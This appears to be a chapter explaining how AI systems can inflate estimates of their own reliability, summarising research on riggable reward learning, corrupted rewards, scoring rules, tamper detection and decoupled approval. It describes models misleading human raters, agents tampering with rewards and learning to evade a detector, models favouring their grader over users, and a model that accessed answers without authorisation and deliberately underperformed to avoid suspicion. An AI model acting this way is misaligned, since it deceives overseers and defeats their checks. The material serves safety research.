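We can trust a system's estimate of its own reliability if the system cannot influence the estimate or gains nothing by doing so. Both conditions are hard to meet when the estimate also sets how freely the system may act. With the correlation-based coefficient, for example, a higher measurement means a smaller penalty, so training can move the chatbot further from its base policy to gain proxy reward. Training then favours anything that raises the measurement, whether or not the feedback has improved.

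Training sometimes favors outputs that happen to pass a check they should fail, even if the system knows nothing about the check. A more capable system may also learn what its raters or tests reward and deliberately act to change the results.

### Fooling a check by selection

Luck alone can inflate the estimate. Suppose the retailer trains 20 reward models, each with a true correlation of 0.5, measures each with 81 audits and keeps the one with the highest measured correlation. That highest measurement averages about 0.64, which lowers the coefficient from 0.87σ to 0.77σ. This is the optimizer's curse again, and fresh audits of the chosen model correct it.

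Fresh audits don't help when selection favours mistakes that the auditors miss. Suppose a fifth of the chatbot's answers are bad. A check passes every good answer and catches 90% of bad ones, except those in one confident style, of which it catches only 10%. At first, one bad answer in twenty has that style, so the check catches 86% of bad answers. The retailer trains the chatbot to imitate the answers that pass, then repeats the process once. Training has cut the share of bad answers to 1.2%, but 81% of those have the confident style, and the check catches only a quarter of them all. A retailer who still assumes it catches 86% will estimate that 0.36% of answers are bad, less than a third of the true share.

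Wen, Zhong and colleagues found a similar effect with human raters in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (2024). They trained models with 7 billion parameters, small by current standards, to answer questions about long passages and to write programs. Raters had three minutes to judge an answer and ten to judge a program.

| Task and training reward | Rise in approval | Wrong outputs approved, before training | Wrong outputs approved, after training |
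|---|---|---|---|
| Questions, reward model for this task | 6.0 points | 41.0% | 65.1% |
| Questions, general reward model | 9.4 points | 46.7% | 70.2% |
| Programs, passing two simple tests | 14.3 points | 29.6% | 47.9% |

The outputs were hardly more correct than before. The trained models invented more convincing evidence for wrong answers, and their wrong programs were harder to read and could pass every test the raters wrote. Raters spent slightly longer on the trained model's programs, so carelessness doesn't explain the result. The flawed rewards probably caused it, because when Wen and colleagues trained models on correctness itself, those models misled raters far less often.

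Agreement with raters would have been a bad measure of reliability in this experiment. In the programming task, the two-test reward correlated with the raters' judgements at 0.59, while the full set of tests that defined correctness correlated at only 0.49. A developer who used agreement with raters to decide how cautious to be would have trusted the flawed reward more than the true one.

### Riggable and uninfluenceable learning

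*Pitfalls of learning a reward function online* (Armstrong, Leike and colleagues, 2020) studies systems that learn what to aim for while they are acting. In its main example, a child asks a parent whether to become a banker or a doctor and treats the first answer as final. Succeeding as a banker earns 10 points if the parent said "banker", and succeeding as a doctor earns 1 point if the parent said "doctor", so the child scores more if the parent says "banker".

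| What the parents would say | Type of learning | Effect of choosing whom to ask |
|---|---|---|
| The same thing, with either career equally likely | Uninfluenceable | None |
| Either career with equal probability, independently of each other | Unriggable but influenceable | Can change the answer, but not the chance of hearing "banker" |
| Mother "banker", father "doctor" | Riggable | Decides the answer |

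A learning process is *unriggable* if its expected conclusion is the same whatever policy the learner follows, and *riggable* otherwise. The expected conclusion is the average of the conclusions that the possible courses of events lead to, weighted by the probability of each course under the policy. A process is *uninfluenceable* if its conclusion depends only on facts that the learner cannot change, so learning means finding out which world the learner is in. This is a stronger condition, so every uninfluenceable process is also unriggable.

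A riggable process can make a learner choose something worse by every standard it might adopt. Suppose asking the mother loses the child 1 point whichever career turns out to be right. The child still asks her, because the 10 points available after asking her, minus the 1 lost, leave 9, and only 1 point is available after asking the father. But if either career is held fixed as the standard, asking the father would have scored 1 point more.

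A process can be unriggable and still be manipulated. Armstrong and colleagues imagine a chess program whose colour depends on a coin flip. It is supposed to earn a point if its own side wins, but before the flip it can reverse this rule and earn the point if the other side wins. The chance that the final goal is "white wins" is one half either way, so the process is unriggable. But the program will reverse the rule, because losing on purpose is much easier than winning.

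Their remedy is for the designer to pick a default policy and use the conclusion that this policy would have led to, without the learner's interference. For example, a system that must maximise whatever reward someone writes in an envelope in an hour's time can write the note itself. The designer can instead have it maximise the reward that the person would have written if the system had never been switched on. A forged note is then no evidence of what that reward is.

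They tested the remedy in a small grid where an agent can visit either parent, collect money (the banker's goal) or collect a stethoscope (the doctor's). Each move reduces the reward by 0.1. The default policy is to ask the mother, so her answer defines the true reward.

| What the parents would say | Standard agent's behaviour | Reward by its own count | True reward | Counterfactual agent's true reward |
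|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mother "banker", father "doctor" | Asks the mother, then takes the money | 9.5 | 9.5 | 9.9 |
| Both "doctor" | Asks nobody and takes the money | 4.9 | −0.1 | 0.9 |
| All four combinations equally likely | Asks the father, who is nearer | 5.2 | 2.45 | 5.0 |

In the first row, the standard agent wastes moves asking a question whose answer it could predict, because the answer counts only after a visit. In the second row, it avoids asking. Until it hears an answer, it gives each career half weight, so it values the money at 5 points even though either parent would have told it to become a doctor.

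### Applying the test to reliability

Armstrong and colleagues apply their test to reward functions. Extending it to reliability would require that the system's actions not change the expected reliability estimate.

Suppose the retailer's reward model correctly judges 90% of answers on stains and 60% of answers on cooking, and customers ask about the two equally often. Auditors estimate its accuracy from a sample of the day's messages. If the chatbot prolongs conversations about stains and shortens those about cooking, the expected estimate rises from 75% towards 90%. The estimate is therefore riggable, but it would not be if the auditors had used a fixed list of questions and the base policy's answers.

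The chess example has a counterpart too. Suppose nobody knows which topic has the better feedback, and the system can swap the labels on the two audit files before anyone opens them. The expected estimate for each topic is 75% with or without the swap, so the process passes the test. But after a swap, the system always has more freedom on the topic with the worse feedback. If the caution coefficient stays moderate when evidence is missing, a system might also avoid audits, as the agent avoided its parents. The retailer can remove that incentive by starting with a high coefficient and lowering it only after audits.

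The counterfactual remedy is to use the reliability that auditors would have measured under the base policy. A system cannot influence audits that finished before its training began, but those audits cover only old behaviour, and feedback often becomes less reliable as a policy changes.

Audits of the new policy cannot pass the simple form of the test, because the policy's behaviour does affect how reliable the feedback is. A better condition is that the expected *error* of the estimate should not depend on the system's actions. A chatbot would meet this condition if it raised the measured reliability of its feedback by sticking to questions the reward model judges well, but not if it did so by charming the auditors.

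### Corrupted reward channels

*Reinforcement Learning with a Corrupted Reward Channel* proves that some assumption about the errors is unavoidable. In its model, every situation has a true reward and an observed reward, both between 0 and 1, and the two can differ. In one example, a household robot finds that standing in the shower short-circuits its reward sensor and produces the highest possible reading.

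Any such world has a mirror world in which each true reward r becomes 1 − r and the corruption changes so that every observed reward stays the same. Because the observations are identical, a policy behaves the same way in both worlds. Its true rewards in the two worlds add up to 1 at each step, so the better it does in one, the worse it does in the other. So if the corruption can take any form, every policy's worst-case loss, compared with the best policy for each world, is at least half that of the worst possible policy.

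Corrupt feedback can still mislead a system that treats the observed reward as evidence instead of as the goal. Even if at most two of 100 situations are corrupt and most of the others are good, a Bayesian system that maximises expected true reward can lose 0.99 per step in the worst case. It settles on the situation whose observed reward looks best. That situation may be corrupt, and more visits won't reveal this because they repeat the same reading.

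The system can do better if it can get feedback about a situation from elsewhere. In ordinary reinforcement learning, the robot gets feedback about the shower only while it is in the shower. If it can also ask someone in the kitchen whether showering is useful, not all of its evidence comes from the faulty sensor. Suppose at most q situations distort the feedback received there. The system can learn the true reward of any situation if it gets feedback about that situation from one place known to be reliable, or from more than 2q places. With q = 2 and five sources, at least three are right, so a majority vote gives the correct answer. This fails if the sources share an error, for example if the same confident tone sways all five raters.

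Without such cross-checks, randomness gives some protection. The paper's quantilizing agent visits every situation, then picks one at random from those with an observed reward of at least δ and stays there. Suppose a fraction c of situations is corrupt, and at least a fraction 1 − δ has an observed reward of δ or more. The agent's average true reward is then at least

δ × [1 − c/(1 − δ)]

The best threshold is δ = 1 − √c. If one situation in 1,000 is corrupt, the guaranteed reward is about 0.94.

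Experiments in a 25-tile grid show why this threshold is hard to set. One corrupt tile has an observed reward of 1 and a true reward of 0, while each goal tile has a true reward of 0.9. The table gives average true rewards.

| Goal tiles | Ordinary learning | δ = 0.2 | δ = 0.5 | δ = 0.8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.01 | 0.38 | 0.13 | 0.05 |
| 2 | 0.03 | 0.59 | 0.62 | 0.50 |
| 4 | 0.01 | 0.74 | 0.67 | 0.77 |

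The formula gives a threshold of δ = 0.8, which was the best of the three settings with four goal tiles and the worst with one or two. The formula assumes that high rewards are plentiful, but they are rare in this grid. The system can't find the right setting from its own readings either. With one goal tile, tuning by observed reward would have selected 0.8, because raising δ from 0.2 to 0.8 increased the observed reward from 0.84 to 0.98, even though the true reward fell from 0.38 to 0.05.

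### Why proper scoring rules are not enough

The retailer could ask the system how reliable its feedback is and reward it for accuracy. A *proper scoring rule* rewards forecasts so that honesty gives the highest expected score. Suppose the system reports the chance that the reward model has judged an answer correctly, and an auditor later records 1 if it has and 0 if it hasn't. The score is −w × (report − result)². If the true chance is p and the system reports p + d, its expected score is

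−w × [p(1 − p) + d²]

Overstating by d therefore costs w × d², and the honest report is best. But suppose each unit of reported reliability also brings freedom worth g to the system. Overstating by d now gives a net gain of

g × d − w × d²

Setting the derivative to zero gives d = g/(2w). With w = 1 and g = 0.2, a system whose feedback is 60% reliable does best by reporting 70%. Raising w to 10 reduces the overstatement to one percentage point, but no finite w removes it, because the penalty for a very small overstatement is always smaller than the gain.

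Boutilier (2011), in *Eliciting Forecasts from Self-interested Experts*, describes a forecaster who advises a mayor on whether to hold a ceremony in a park or in a banquet hall owned by the forecaster's relative. Suppose the mayor moves indoors when the forecast chance of rain reaches 50%, the move is worth 0.04 to the forecaster, and w = 1. The forecaster then gains by reporting 50% whenever the true chance is between 30% and 50%. A retailer who loosens a penalty once reported reliability passes a threshold creates the same incentive. Boutilier notes that keeping the decision rule secret weakens the incentive but does not remove it.

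Boutilier proves that honesty is the best strategy only if the payment subtracts the forecaster's own benefit from the decision, so the retailer would have to know g. If the retailer subtracts 0.15 per unit when g is 0.2, the forecaster keeps a stake of 0.05 and still gains by overstating by 2.5 percentage points. g is hard to estimate for a trained system because the value of freedom depends on which exploits the system could find.

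Audits with fines can leave a similar gap. *Scoring Rules for Performative Binary Prediction* (2022) models audits that are more likely to expose larger misreports. If that chance grows with d², a fine of c adds to w, so the best overstatement is g/(2(w + c)). An expected fine proportional to d would remove the incentive to overstate once it exceeded g per unit of d, but auditors would have to detect even tiny misreports fairly often.

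A reporter with no stake has g = 0, so an ordinary scoring rule is enough. The reporter could be a separate model that is trained only to predict audit results and whose training never depends on how much reward the chatbot earns.

### Separate estimators and random audits

A system can still fool an estimator that has no stake in the result. In *Avoiding Tampering Incentives in Deep RL via Decoupled Approval*, Uesato, Kumar and colleagues (2020) trained agents to collect apples in a simulated world that stores each reward as the distance between two blocks. An agent could raise its recorded reward by moving the blocks. They also trained a neural network to detect this tampering. Tested on an agent it had not seen before, the network flagged every episode that contained tampering.

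They then trained a new agent and penalized it whenever the detector fired. This agent learned to move both blocks a little at a time, and in 46% of episodes it tampered without setting off the detector. The earlier test had measured the detector's accuracy only on agents that had not trained against it.

Uesato and colleagues suggest using a detector only to decide whether to release a system. This keeps the detector out of the training signal, but a developer who retrains the system until the detector no longer flags it is still selecting for systems that evade the detector.

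If the retailer picks answers to audit at random after the chatbot has given them, the chatbot cannot steer the auditors towards its best work. Deterring exploits also requires a large enough penalty. Suppose an exploit gains 1 point, the retailer audits 2% of answers, and auditors recognise the exploit half the time. The exploit is then caught 1% of the time, so the penalty must exceed 100 points to deter it. No penalty deters an exploit that auditors never recognise, and Wen and colleagues' raters approved up to 70% of wrong answers.

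### Reusing held-out tests

Audits are expensive, so the retailer will be tempted to reuse them. Suppose it has 1,000 audited answers, half of them good. It tries 100 rules that guess at random which answers are good, reverses any rule that scores below 50%, and combines them by majority vote. The combined rule scores about 60% on these answers but only 50% on new ones, because each score revealed a little about which audited answers were good and the vote combined that information.

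*Generalization in Adaptive Data Analysis and Holdout Reuse* (2015) offers a defence called Thresholdout, which lets the analyst query the held-out data without direct access to it. Thresholdout compares a rule's score on the training data with its score on the held-out data. If the scores are close, it returns the training score, which reveals very little about the held-out data. If they differ, it returns the held-out score with random noise added and counts the query towards a fixed limit. It stops answering once the limit is reached.

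According to *The Generic Holdout* (2018), the number of bad hypotheses this method can handle grows only with the square of the size of the held-out set, so doubling the number of audits allows about four times as many. If a retailer checks reliability after every training step, that limit has to cover the whole run. The method prevents the labels from leaking, but it can't correct wrong labels.

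### Decoupled approval

Uesato and colleagues mainly propose collecting feedback on actions other than the one the agent takes. A supervisor rates how good an action would be, taking its later consequences into account. At each step, the agent draws two actions independently from its policy. It carries out one, the supervisor rates the other, and training uses only that rating.

Suppose an agent can work, which deserves a rating of 1, or tamper, which deserves 0 but adds 10 to any rating given at that moment. With ordinary feedback, tampering earns 10 and working earns 1. With decoupled feedback, suppose the policy chooses each action half the time:

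average rating of "work" = 1 + 0.5 × 10 = 6

average rating of "tamper" = 0 + 0.5 × 10 = 5

Tampering raises both averages by 5, so the average for working is still 1 higher and training favours working. This holds even if the supervisor doesn't recognise tampering.

The proof assumes that tampering changes all ratings by the same amount. Uesato and colleagues say this is too strong for many real settings, because some actions may raise only their own ratings. Suppose tampering adds 10 only to ratings of tampering. If the policy tampers half the time, tampering has an average rating of 5 and working has an average of 1, but working has the higher average when the policy tampers less than a tenth of the time. This fits their suggestion that the method may be safe if such actions remain rare.

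| Training method | Episodes with tampering | Average true return |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary reinforcement learning | 78% | 1.0 |
| Ordinary learning with detector | 84% | 1.2 |
| Approval of the action taken | 18% | 13.4 |
| Decoupled approval | 6% | 13.7 |
| Training with rewards that cannot be altered | 6% | 14.8 |

Most of the improvement came from using approval as feedback. An agent that seeks only immediate approval has no reason to cross the room to reach the blocks, though it may tamper if it passes them. Decoupling removed most of the remaining tampering. However, the approval came from a network trained on the true rewards, so it was unrealistically good.

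For the retailer, decoupling would mean asking customers to rate answers from other conversations. A chatbot that pleads for five stars might still put a customer in a generous mood, but training would not reinforce the plea. Customers could also prefer a confident tone in every answer they rate, and decoupling would not correct that bias.

### Models that side with their grader

These defences become more important if training teaches models to follow whatever scores them. *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026) tested this in models from OpenAI's o3 training run, taken before any safety training. A model that serves its users behaves the same as one that serves its grader when users and grader prefer the same thing, so the researchers made those preferences conflict. They trained one copy of a model on invented documents stating,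 for example, that the grader prefers one coding style and users prefer another, and trained a second copy on documents stating the reverse. The difference between the copies' behaviour shows whose preference the model follows.

Across 14 coding tests, models from later in the run sided with the grader more. Their choices changed comparatively little in conflicts that did not involve the grader, such as users against OpenAI's leadership. The researchers also tested honesty with a task that the model could finish only by breaking a promise to its supervisor. The table shows how often it broke the promise.

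| Stage of training | Told that the grader rewards finishing the task | Told that the grader rewards honesty |
|---|---|---|
| Early | 40% | 24% |
| Late | 87% | 9% |

According to the documents in both conditions, OpenAI's leadership wanted the opposite of what the grader rewarded. The late model's honesty therefore depended mostly on what it expected the grader to reward. An auditor who tested the late model while it expected a reward for honesty would have rated it much more trustworthy than the early model.

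The evidence comes from one training run and mostly from short tasks. On two of the four main coding tests, the increase was small or uncertain. A separate comparison supports the link with training. After the model gpt-oss-120b learned to cheat on programming tests, its average shift towards the grader's preferred style rose from 33 to 86 percentage points. For another model, Kimi K2.5, it rose only from 2 to 15.

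Some models already adjust their behaviour to suit a check, though Højmark and colleagues did not test whether a model would inflate a reliability estimate to win more freedom. When the prompt included the conflict between grader and user, some models recognised it as a test. One sided with users, reasoning that graders would reward that choice. The paper also cites an Anthropic report on a Claude Mythos model that gained unauthorised access to the correct answers for a task. The model then deliberately submitted a worse solution because a perfect score "would look suspicious if anyone checks".

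This is why Højmark and colleagues changed the models' beliefs through training instead of stating the grader's preference in the prompt. They are unsure how long the method will work, since a more capable model might recognize the belief as implanted and hide its real preferences.
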